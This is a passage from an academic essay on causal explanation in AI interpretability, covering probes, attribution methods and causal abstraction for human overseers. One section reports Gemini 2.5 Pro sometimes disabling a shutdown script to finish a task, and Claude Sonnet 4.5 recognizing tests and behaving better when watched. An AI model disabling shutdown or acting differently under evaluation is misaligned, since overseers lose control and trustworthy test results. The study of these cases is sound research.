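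Thomas Blanchard's reply, which Buijsman adopts, is that an explanation must also be specific, meaning that it leaves out factors irrelevant to the case at hand. To test this, we keep the favoured variable at its actual value and vary the others. As long as the card is red, adding food or a tickle changes neither its colour nor the pecking, so "red" is more specific than "something stimulating", which includes those irrelevant factors. The test doesn't favour "scarlet" over "red", because the other shades can't be varied independently. Making a scarlet card crimson stops it from being scarlet. Buijsman would therefore pick the most abstract of the equally specific variables.

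Woodward, who answered Franklin-Hall in 2018, has also proposed guidelines for choosing variables. One is that changing a variable should have a definite effect. Total cholesterol is a poor variable by this standard if only the low-density kind causes heart disease, because raising someone's total by ten points may be harmful or harmless, depending on which kind increased. The grammatical-number direction from the projection experiment has the same weakness if it mixes number with rarity.

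For images, the advice gives sensible results. We could explain why the classifier labelled the picture of the dragonfly a banana by citing the exact colour values of several thousand pixels, the yellow shovel, or the fact that the picture is mostly yellow. Buijsman expects the last explanation to be best, since the classifier probably doesn't depend on those exact pixels. This is a guess about how the classifier would label other yellow pictures, and an engineer could check it in minutes by moving the yellow around.

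The candidates inside a network are less familiar. Suppose a model refuses a loan whenever the sum of two activations, a and b, is at least 1, and for one applicant a = 0.7 and b = 0.5. Citing both values is accurate but too detailed, because 0.6 and 0.6 would give the same sum and the same refusal. Citing the whole layer adds thousands of other numbers that make no difference. Citing a alone leaves out b, which the refusal also depends on. The proportional choice is the sum, which is also one of the directions in activation space that researchers look for. Proportionality therefore gives them a reason to prefer directions to single neurons when the rest of the network responds only to the direction.

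However, proportionality can only rank variables that someone has already thought of. A person looking at the picture of the dragonfly will soon come up with "yellow". Nobody has a comparable list of candidate variables for the thousands of activations in one layer of a language model, and the sum of a and b is only one of infinitely many combinations that researchers could try. They also need to know how the model responds to many interventions before they can tell which combination is proportional, so the principle can't replace the experiments.

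The question someone asks does narrow the choice of explanation. Suppose the bank's model can approve a loan, refuse it, or send it to a member of staff. The sum of a and b may explain why the model refused the loan instead of approving it, while some other activation explains why it didn't send the case to staff. Franklin-Hall is right that nothing in Woodward's account picks between these explanations in advance, but an overseer who has to decide whether to reverse the refusal needs the first one, because reversing it means approving the loan.

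## Decision analysis: when an overseer needs a cause

Besides reversing a loan refusal, an overseer can block an output, pass it to a colleague, keep the model out of service, ask engineers to change the model, or tell an applicant what to do differently. A reliable prediction is enough for some of these actions, but others are likely to fail unless someone knows what the output depends on.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

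*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two people who could each use a study of rain to make a decision. One faces a drought and is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance. The other sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work. The dance is worth paying for only if it causes rain. An umbrella has no effect on the weather, so the second person only needs to know how likely rain is.

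A formula expresses the difference. Let X₀ be the act, Y the outcome and π the payoff. A small increase in X₀ changes the payoff by

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the act's value with the outcome held fixed. An umbrella is worth more in the rain, so calculating this term requires a prediction of Y. The factor ∂Y/∂X₀ is the act's effect on the outcome, and estimating it requires causal knowledge. An umbrella has no effect on the rain, so this factor is zero and only the prediction is needed. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a rain dance has no value apart from any rain it brings, so the first term is zero and only the causal part remains.

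Their real example is hip and knee replacement. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile if the patient soon dies of something else. They trained a statistical model on the records of 65,395 patients in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, and tested it on 32,695 others. About 4 percent of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, but among the tenth with the highest predicted risk, 24 percent did. The model may have relied on anything that correlates with death, but that doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know which patients will live long enough to benefit.

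Kleinberg and colleagues left out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused them. Their prediction problem therefore rests on a causal assumption, that the surgery does not affect the outcome. The decision to block a model's output rests on a similar assumption, that blocking prevents the harm. The overseer already knows this because a blocked output reaches nobody, so the only open question is whether the output is harmful. Engineers who edit a model, however, don't know in advance what the edit will do.

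Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, likewise separate actions that modify a model's output from actions that change what people do with it. Applied to an overseer, the distinction looks like this:

| Act | What someone must know |
|---|---|
| Block an output | How likely it is to be harmful |
| Escalate it to a colleague | How likely it is to be harmful, and how well the colleague judges |
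| Decline to deploy the model | How often it will produce harmful outputs |
| Edit or steer the model | How the output depends on the weights or activations that engineers will change |
| Retrain the model | How its outputs depend on the training data or method |
| Tell an applicant what to change | How the output depends on the inputs, and how the applicant's actions affect those inputs |

Engineers can sometimes retrain a model successfully without knowing why it went wrong. They change the training data, run the old and new versions of the model on the same inputs, and keep the better one. This comparison is itself an experiment that answers a what-if question about the training data, but it leaves many other what-if questions unanswered.

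### What a probe is worth

Suppose that 1 percent of a model's outputs are harmful, and that a probe flags 95 percent of the harmful outputs and 2 percent of the good ones. Out of 10,000 outputs, 100 are harmful and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 good ones. The chance that a flagged output is harmful is then

95 / (95 + 198) = 0.32

About two alarms in three are false, but the overseer may still be right to act on them. Let H be the loss from releasing a harmful output and B the loss from blocking a good one. Blocking every flagged output stops 95 harmful outputs and 198 good ones, so blocking is better if 95H > 198B, or roughly H > 2.1B. If H is ten times B, blocking is clearly right.

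The overseer can use the same numbers for the other decisions that need only a prediction. Without a probe, the overseer could only release everything or block everything, and declining to deploy the model amounts to blocking everything. Blocking everything is better than releasing everything only if a missed harm is more than 99 times as bad as a needless block. For escalation, a flagged output has a 0.68 chance of being good, so blocking it has an expected loss of 0.68B. Consulting a colleague who always judges correctly is therefore worthwhile if the review costs less than 0.68B.

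None of this required anyone to know why the probe works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, does not count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its outputs. An overseer who only wants to block harmful outputs can use a probe without knowing how the network computes them.

The overseer does need accurate error rates. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of bail decisions, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues stress that the value of a prediction depends on knowing the payoffs and on having unbiased estimates of what would have happened under other decisions. An overseer who inspects only the outputs the probe flags will not find out how many harmful ones it missed.

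### Changing what the probe reads

Engineers may not be able to repair a model by forcing down an activation that is high when its outputs are harmful. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, later layers may never use what a probe detects.

Suppose the activation is like unit A in the toy network, which has no effect on the output. Forcing it down leaves all 100 harmful outputs as they were, but the probe no longer flags any of them. With H = 10B, and B as the unit of cost, the results for 10,000 outputs are:

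| Policy | Harmful outputs released | Good outputs blocked | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Block everything | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Block flagged outputs | 5 | 198 | 248 |
| Force the activation down, then block flagged outputs | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |

The edit has repaired nothing and has also disabled the alarm. Someone who watched only the probe would think it had worked perfectly.

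Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, found a milder version of this problem in medical triage. They gave 400 cases to the language model Qwen 2.5 7B. Doctors had judged 144 of the cases to be hazards, such as a dangerous drug interaction, but the model's answers flagged only 65 of these. A probe on one layer did far better, with an AUROC of 0.982, which means it scores a randomly chosen hazard above a randomly chosen harmless case about 98 percent of the time.

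Attempts to use the activations to correct the model were much less successful. Basu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a longer list of features, only a minority of which are active at once. They found 3,695 features associated with hazards and held the top 20 at their average level for hazards the model had recognized. This corrected none of the 79 missed hazards. They also steered the model along the direction that separated recognized from missed hazards. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 but made the model miss 4 that it had previously caught. These counts cover only hazards, not the harmless cases that steering may have turned into false alarms.

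The failure with the 20 features is weaker evidence than it looks, because the autoencoder had only 400 cases to learn from and may have found poor features. The probe's success may partly reflect where the cases came from. A doctor wrote 200 of them, including 132 hazards, while the other 200 were real patient messages with only 12 hazards. A probe that only distinguished the two sources would have an AUROC of about 0.83. Basu and colleagues sensibly suggest using the probe to flag cases for human review, which needs only a prediction, but a clinic should first measure the probe's accuracy on real messages alone.

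### When an indicator stops being enough

An overseer can adjust to some changes in conditions by redoing the arithmetic, without knowing anything about causes. If harmful outputs become ten times rarer and the probe's error rates stay the same, only about one flag in 22 is correct, so blocking flagged outputs is justified only if a missed harm is more than 21 times as bad as a needless block. An overseer who judged it ten times as bad should now stop blocking.

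A change in the relationship between the activation and the harm is harder to deal with. Suppose the activation responds to long prompts, and most harmful requests in the test data happened to be long. The probe will flag harmless requests when the company signs up lawyers who paste in whole contracts. An engineer who knows what drives the activation can foresee this, but one who knows only the error rates will learn of it after it happens.

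Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*. They accept that purely statistical methods may be enough when a designer has one aim and expects only limited changes, such as a specific shift that has already been observed. But when a model must stay accurate, fair and robust at once, the designer has to separate stable dependencies from accidental ones, and generally can't do so from observational data.

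An indicator also becomes unreliable when someone optimizes against it, because the score can then improve while the harm continues.

Finally, an overseer may have to give reasons to someone else. "The alarm went off, and it is right about a third of the time" may justify holding an output back for review. But it doesn't explain why a model refused someone a loan, and the applicant can't use it to dispute the refusal. Orgad and colleagues make a similar point about radiologists, who need to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features. A radiologist who cites a feature that the model ignored gives the patient a false reason, even if the diagnosis is right.

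### Judging findings by their use

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks and would work on practical problems instead. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends trying the simplest methods first and measuring progress with proxy tasks, which researchers can test on today's models and which track a more distant goal.

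The team's main example comes from another company, Anthropic. Its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognizing when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with this recognition. When they subtracted that direction from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8 percent. Their understanding of the model was highly incomplete, but it was enough to show that the test results had been falsely reassuring.

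This interventional finding supports at least one what-if answer, namely that without that direction, the model would have behaved worse on the tests. It doesn't establish that the model behaved worse because it no longer recognized the tests. The subtraction might have made the model more careless in general, which would violate condition M2. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty of the work.

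In a second case, which did not involve activations, the team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that the computer would shut down before it had finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model's written reasoning suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

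That experiment passes Woodward's test, since it shows that the behaviour depended on whether the prompt ranked the two instructions. The word "confused" goes further than the evidence, because a model with a strong tendency to finish its task, which gave way only to an explicit order, would have behaved in the same way. The difference may not matter to an overseer who only wants the model to shut down when told. It would matter to one who has to predict what the model will do when the prompt doesn't rank the instructions.

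The pragmatic approach therefore keeps what-if questions. Its suggested proxy tasks include finding the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model from deceiving, and predicting the result of an intervention before making it. The team no longer judges methods by internal measures. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, largely trying to make them reproduce activations more accurately, and found it hard to say what an improvement meant. It learned more by predicting that probes built on autoencoder features would perform better on unfamiliar data, and finding that they mostly didn't.

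Joshi and colleagues use the failure of such probes to argue for the opposite side. In their view, success on a proxy task is evidence about other cases only if it rules out internal explanations that would also succeed on the task but fail elsewhere. The training data for these probes did not determine which features would remain predictive. A causal analysis specifies what must be true for a result to carry over, so engineers can check it before deployment.

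They also accept that different uses need different amounts of knowledge. Suppose a network represents a request's danger, a, and its rudeness, b, but researchers have recovered only the mixtures u = a + b and v = a − b. A probe can still recover danger exactly, because a = (u + v)/2. But an engineer who mistakes u for danger and lowers it by 2, leaving v alone, will lower both danger and rudeness by 1. Such mixtures are good enough for blocking dangerous requests, but not for editing the model's response to danger alone.

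The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector might do very well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and then miss strategic deception. It recommends continued testing on different data. Joshi and colleagues would rather know in advance which data to worry about. An overseer who can inspect outputs every day and easily replace a failing probe can follow the pragmatic advice. If a single miss would be a disaster, the overseer can't wait for the probe to fail, and the causal analysis is worth the effort. Testing is still necessary, since the assumptions the analysis identifies may be false.

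### What "to a human" adds

So far, it has been enough that someone knows what the output depends on. When the explanation is for an overseer, the overseer must also be able to use it. In *Explanatory Power*, Saatsi (2022) distinguishes a "factive" dimension of explanatory power (how an explanation relates to the world) from a "pragmatic" one (how it relates to the people who use it to gain understanding).

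Petri Ylikoski and Jaakko Kuorikoski share Woodward's view that explanations answer what-if questions, and in 2010 they proposed a longer list of explanatory virtues. An explanation is better if it is less sensitive to changes in background conditions, more precise about the outcome, more accurate, and better integrated with other knowledge. They also include cognitive salience, which is how easily people can follow the explanation and see what it implies.

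Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant whenever 7x − 245 < 0, where x is income in thousands of dollars. We could also say that the model refuses anyone who earns less than $35,000. The two statements give the same answer to every what-if question, but most people can use only the second in their heads. *Mathematics and Explanatory Generality* (2019) makes the related claim that mathematics adds generality to scientific explanations only by making information about physical dependencies easier to grasp "for creatures like us".

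The virtues can conflict. For example, adding the applicant's savings, debts and job history to the rule may make it more accurate but harder to follow. The fact that an explanation is easy to understand is also not evidence that it is true, and Orgad and colleagues treat understandability and faithfulness to the model as independent properties.

Páez's *Axe the X in XAI* proposes asking whether AI methods provide understanding instead of whether they provide explanations, and defines understanding by a person's success in using a system. The proposal draws on work by Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, who equate understanding something with the ability to answer what-if questions about it and to work out how to bring about a desired change. Their definition applies Woodward's requirement to the person instead of the explanation. It also makes understanding testable, because an experimenter can ask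 people to predict what a model will do and count their mistakes.

Páez thinks the amount of causal detail a person needs depends on the context. A scientist may need a detailed map of the causal relationships. Other users may do well with a surrogate model, a simplified imitation of the original, such as a small decision tree that tolerates some spurious correlations. Páez says such a model needs to be "causal enough".

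How much an overseer needs to understand about a model depends on what they are going to do. The rule that a bank's model approves car owners may help a clerk estimate how many of next month's applications will succeed. But if the model looks only at income, the clerk would be wrong to advise a refused applicant to buy a car. Using a system successfully is also not enough to show understanding, because an overseer who blocks an output whenever an alarm sounds may be very successful without understanding anything about the model. Understanding the model requires being able to answer what-if questions about it.

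Woodward's account requires an explanation to answer what-if questions, but it sets no limit on the time or skill needed to work out the answers. A language model written out as one enormous function can therefore pass the test and be useless to everyone. For an explanation meant for an overseer, the account also needs to specify who the person is, how long they have, and which what-if questions bear on the decision. A loan officer with five minutes might need to know whether the model would have approved the same application from a different address, and could ignore thousands of other questions that a complete description would answer. These requirements add to Woodward's causal test and cannot replace it. A barometer is easy to read, but its reading doesn't explain a storm, because moving the needle would not change the weather.

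## Mathematical results on attributions and causal mappings

A loan officer with five minutes could read a list of attribution scores, which reduces a bank's model to one number for each entry on an application. Whether the officer can use the scores to answer any what-if question depends on how the method computes them, and mathematicians can settle this by proof for the most popular methods. They have also proved results about more ambitious findings, which match a network's internals to a short algorithm that a person can follow.

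### Two formulas for attribution

Shapley values and integrated gradients both compare the actual input x with a baseline x′, such as an application with every entry set to zero. They then divide the difference in output among the features.

Shapley values go back to a 1953 proposal by Lloyd Shapley for dividing the winnings of a game among its players. Let U be the set of all n features. For any subset T, let g(T) be the model's output when the features in T have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values, minus the output at the baseline. The Shapley value of feature i is

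φᵢ = Σ [g(T ∪ {i}) − g(T)] / (n · C(n − 1, |T|))

The sum runs over every subset T that leaves out i, and C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of ways to choose |T| features from the other n − 1. With these weights, φᵢ is the average change in the output when someone switches feature i from baseline to actual, if they switch all the features one at a time in random order.

Integrated gradients move all the features together instead, in a straight line from baseline to actual:

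IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The score answers a different question, namely how much of the total change comes from feature i when every feature moves in proportion.

Shapley values and integrated gradients can disagree, as they do for f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂² with both features at 1 and a baseline of 0 for both. The output rises from 0 to 1. Switching on either feature alone leaves it at 0, so whichever feature switches second gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 1/2 and 1/2. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, both features equal α and the derivatives are α² and 2α², so the integrated gradients are 1/3 and 2/3. Yet setting either feature to 0 while the other stays at 1 lowers the output by 1. An overseer therefore can't use either set of scores to find out what the output would have been without one of the features.

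Both methods are complete, which means that their scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output. This makes the scores look like a bill with every item accounted for. With only one feature, it also fixes the score before anyone looks at how the model behaves between the two points. For example, f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x² both receive an attribution of 1 at x = 1 with a baseline of 0:

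| Input | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 |
| g(x) = 3x − 2x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |

The score correctly describes what would have happened at 0. But suppose the bank approves loans when the output is at least 1.05. An applicant who raises x from 1 to 1.1 gets the loan under f but moves further from approval under g.

### Observing a feature and setting it

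In practice the baseline is often a whole population of past applications, and the method fills in the features outside T with values drawn from that population. It can draw only from applications that match this one on the features in T, which is what an observer would see, or from all applications, as if someone had set the features in T by hand.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show with a tiny example that the choice matters. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so it ignores x₂. Each feature is 0 or 1 equally often, and x₂ is always an exact copy of x₁. For an input with both at 1, the expected outputs are:

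| Features held at 1 | Expected output by observation | Expected output by intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The scores must add up to 1/2, the difference between 1 and the average output. Computed by observation, x₂'s score is ½[(1 − ½) + (1 − 1)] = 1/4, half the total. Computed by intervention, its score is ½[(½ − ½) + (1 − 1)] = 0, and x₁'s score is the full 1/2. Like unit A in the toy network, the copied feature x₂ predicts the output perfectly but has no effect on it.

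Janzing and colleagues conclude that only the interventional version measures what the model depends on. They distinguish facts about the applicant from the values entered into the model. Anyone can enter a different income without changing anything about the applicant, so computing the interventional scores requires no knowledge of how income, age and savings affect one another in the world. They directed this argument at SHAP, the most widely used Shapley software. Its designers, Lundberg and Lee, had justified it with the observational version and used the interventional one as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was correct and that attempts to improve it made it worse.

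Aas, Jullum and Løland took the opposite position for risk management, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). They object that the interventional version runs the model on inputs that never occur, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 in the example. A trained network may behave erratically on such inputs, which would distort the scores. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) accepts this objection but notes a drawback of the observational version, which requires an additional model of how the features are related. For someone overseeing a single refusal, the objection makes the interventional score less reliable, because the score depends on impossible applications. But the observational score is still wrong about the model when it credits an entry the model ignores.

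*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) describes a third option alongside these two, which is to intervene on the applicant's circumstances and let the other features respond. This option suits advice to people like the graduate whose better-paid job also reset their years with an employer. If x₂ caused x₁ in the world, this option would correctly assign credit to x₂, even though the model doesn't use it.

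Conversely, a model can use a feature that has no statistical connection to what it predicts. Suppose a model estimates the weight of some goods by subtracting the weight of their box from the reading on the scale. The box's weight is unrelated to the weight of the goods, but the estimate would be wrong without it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticizes Shapley values, integrated gradients and several other methods for crediting such features, which statisticians call suppressor variables. This criticism seems mistaken if the goal is to explain the model's output, since entering a different box weight would change the output, and the feature therefore deserves credit. The risk is that someone will take the feature's score as evidence that the box's weight is related to the weight of the goods.

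### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem with f and g arises for every attribution method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that when a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

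The theorems rest on two assumptions. First, there must be room to vary the feature on either side of its actual value, and the baseline must give some weight to values outside the range the question is about. A single training example outside that range is enough to meet the baseline condition. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough that, for any behaviour within that range, it contains models that behave that way there and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this second assumption.

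Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the actual input and any score, some model has both. For example, suppose a model has one feature, x, with an actual value of 1 and a baseline of 0, and the output equals x between 0.9 and 1.1. To get a score of −5, we can let the output fall in a straight line from 6 at x = 0 to 0.9 at x = 0.9. The score is then 1 − 6 = −5, although raising x slightly from 1 raises the output.

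The main theorem turns this into a limit on what anyone can infer. Suppose an overseer sees only the score and must say whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. Let p be the chance of a correct answer for whichever rising model the overseer judges worst, and q the same chance for falling models. Then

p + q ≤ 1

Tossing a coin without looking at the score gives p = q = 1/2, so the score does not improve on guessing. The same limit applies to telling whether the model responds to a feature at all. For example, a model that outputs 4x(1 − x) gets a score of 0 at x = 1 with a baseline of 0, even though its output at x = 0.5 is 1. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that researchers studying the eligibility rules of cancer trials took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on survival.

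The theorem alone leaves open whether the scores fail on ordinary trained models, since p and q are worst cases. Bilodeau and colleagues tried to address this in two ways. They examined a simple family of models, axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. For suitable baselines, the sign of the score differed from that of the slope at x = 1 in between 25 and 50 percent of cases. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and compared the scores with the effect of changing a feature by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. These average results do not show that the scores will fail for any given model, but they leave the burden of proof with whoever relies on the scores.

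The theorems do not apply to some models and tasks. If the model is linear, every common method recovers its behaviour exactly. For a small enough change, the gradient (the slope of the output at the actual input) is reliable. At x = 1 it is 1 for f and −1 for g, which correctly distinguishes the two. For larger changes, the gradient soon becomes misleading. A slope of −1 predicts that g is 1.5 at x = 0.5, but the true value is 1.

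The surest way around the problem is to run the model again. If its output can't change abruptly, a feature that matters must affect the output over a range of values, and enough random trials will land in that range. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a model's response to a small change in ten pixels of a watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. An overseer's question about a loan is usually much narrower, such as whether the model would have approved the same application with an income of $35,000. A clerk can answer that by changing the income and rerunning the model.

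### Matching a network to an algorithm

Rerunning the model on new inputs shows what its output depends on, but not how the network computes it. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) look for a short algorithm that people could follow in place of the full list of weights and activations. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such an algorithm faithfully simplifies the network.

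Call the network L and the algorithm H. A translation τ turns any state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and ω turns a change i to the network into the corresponding change to the algorithm. H is an abstraction of L if, for every change that ω covers,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H with ω(i))

In words, we get the same result whether we change the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the change and run the algorithm with it. The algorithm must therefore match the network's behavior under interventions as well as its ordinary output. This is Woodward's requirement in mathematical form, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) cites him for it.

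Their running example is a puzzle that psychologists give to children and apes. Someone sees two pairs of objects and must say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or both contain different ones. The four objects are represented by x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1. An obvious algorithm sets B₁ to 1 if x₁ = x₂, sets B₂ to 1 if x₃ = x₄, and answers yes if B₁ = B₂.

In a simplified version of the network that they match to it, four units compute H₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), H₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), H₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄) and H₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃). The output is y = |(H₁ + H₂) − (H₃ + H₄)|, and y = 0 means yes. The hypothesis is that H₃ and H₄ together correspond to B₂.

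An interchange intervention tests this with a base input, whose result we observe, and a source input, which supplies a replacement value. Let the base be (1, 1, 0, 1), for which both the algorithm and the network output no, and let the source be (1, 0, 1, 1).

1. Run the algorithm on the source and record B₂. It is 1, because the last two objects match.
2. Run the algorithm on the base, but set B₂ to 1. Since B₁ is also 1, the answer changes to yes.
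3. Run the network on the source and record H₃ and H₄. Both are 0.
4. Run the network on the base, overwrite H₃ and H₄ with zeros, and let the output respond. It falls from 1 to 0, which means yes.

The network's output matched the algorithm's prediction. Researchers repeat this test for many pairs of inputs, and the interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the two match. Steps 3 and 4 are activation patching, as described earlier, but here researchers also use the algorithm to predict the effect of each patch beforehand.

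Networks that have learned the puzzle from examples are harder to match to the algorithm. In one, researchers found no separate groups of units for B₁ and B₂, and could locate the two variables only after rotating the axes of a layer so that each new coordinate was a mixture of many activations. The test then also needs an alignment map, which converts the activations to the new coordinates before the experimenter swaps one coordinate between runs, and converts everything back afterwards. Distributed alignment search finds the rotation by repeatedly adjusting it to increase interchange accuracy, the same measure that later counts as evidence for the algorithm.

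### How many explanations fit

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether tests like these single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every candidate explanation.

They removed units and connections from the network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. They then labelled each circuit's units as logic gates in every way that fitted the activations, which gave an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit and 45,543 in all. They also worked in the other direction, taking just two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching for places in the network where each could be running. They found 159 mappings with perfect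 interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 for labelled circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for mappings. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, but only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 circuits in part of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

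There is less conflict than these totals suggest. A labelled circuit only has to reproduce the output when it runs alone and have activations that fit its labels, so most of the 45,543 have never been tested with an interchange intervention. The 159 mappings have, but XOR has just four possible inputs (apart from some added noise), so the test is easy to pass. Méloux and colleagues also count two mappings as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But if one unit passes a value to another, both units carry it, so it is correct to locate the value in either one.

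Other kinds of multiplicity are equally harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a single circuit can have several interpretations at different levels of detail, and accepts this because interpretations could not be compared otherwise. For example, "the output equals the input" and "B copies the input and the output copies B" were both true of the toy network.

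Redundancy is a harder problem. If we change the toy network so that y is 1 when either A or B is 1, a circuit with A alone reproduces every output, and so does a circuit with B alone. The two explanations are equally simple, so preferring the simpler one does not help. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) contains a case of this sort, in which a symmetry of the model exchanges two minimal explanations. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) attributes the problem to the method, which finds too many sufficient causes because it treats low-level parts as the variables of a high-level explanation. In the toy network, the correct explanation is that y = 1 if A = 1 or B = 1, and an experimenter can discover it by setting A and B separately and together.

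### When the mapping does the work

A rotation is a modest kind of alignment map. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be modest, and some researchers believe that networks store certain information in more tangled ways. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible map is allowed, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it. The proof assumes that:

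- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can;
- every layer gives different activations for different inputs;
- every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to go with the steps of the algorithm;
- the network gives the right outputs for the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Because the activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can determine which inputs are involved, compute the algorithm's answer, and choose activations that make the network produce that answer. Similarly, a code book written after the fact can turn any string of letters into any message.

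Sutter and colleagues then showed that such maps can be learned in practice. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. Using flexible maps, they perfectly matched an algorithm that checks the order of the names to language models with random weights, which could not do the task. Maps restricted to rotations came close to a perfect match only for a fully trained model.

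A flexible map failed when the test sentences contained names that were not in its training data, because its success on familiar names had come from memorizing them. Testing a map on new kinds of input therefore catches some false matches. Geiger, Harding and Icard similarly argue that questions about which maps to allow are best studied together with generalization and prediction. Such tests do not catch every false match, since the maps did generalize to new sentences with familiar names, even for random models.

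*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the obvious response, allowing only linear maps, isn't safe either. Suppose, for example, that a small network for adding numbers has computed the total, s, by some layer, and the later layers only output it. Another unit, c, is 1 when the last digits carry and −1 when they don't, but nothing in the network uses c. The hypothesis to test is that the network adds by keeping track of the carry at this layer.

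We can change coordinates to u = c and v = s − 5c, so that s = v + 5u. For 27 + 64, c is 1 and s is 91, so v is 86. Replacing u with its value from 18 + 11, where nothing carries and u = −1, gives s = 86 − 5 = 81. The algorithm predicts the same answer for 27 + 64 with the carry left out. The swap also gives the predicted answer for every other pair of sums, so the hypothesis gets perfect interchange accuracy even though the unit c does nothing. Overwriting c itself would have left the answer at 91. The swap violates condition M2 because it changed the output by changing s, a route that bypasses c.

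Sutter and colleagues call u a parasite feature. They prove that such a feature must exist for linear maps if one direction in the activations separates the inputs by some property, another steers the output, and the inputs are separated well enough for the steering to work. Under stricter conditions, they prove the same for rotations.

Sutter and colleagues found what looks like a real case in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 percent accuracy. A rotation, followed by a linear adjustment to two coordinates, let them control the carry. But when they deleted those two coordinates, the model still got 98.8 percent of its sums right. Deleting two random coordinates left accuracy at about 99.1 percent. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of the model may have made up for the loss, so this is strong evidence but not proof. The result suggests an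 easy check, which is to remove the supposed cause and see whether accuracy falls.

### Explanations that agree on the overseer's questions

Méloux and colleagues suggest that it may not matter to someone with practical aims that explanations are not unique. Physicists, for example, have long used two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes a realist, who wants the network's true algorithm and so needs evidence that singles it out, from a pragmatist, who judges an explanation by how useful it is for a task.

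Whether it matters to an overseer which of two rival explanations is right depends on where they disagree. One algorithm for XOR checks whether at least one input is 1 but not both. Another checks whether the first input is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. They give the same output for all four inputs, so an overseer who only asks what the output would have been for a different input can use either without harm, even if the network runs the other.

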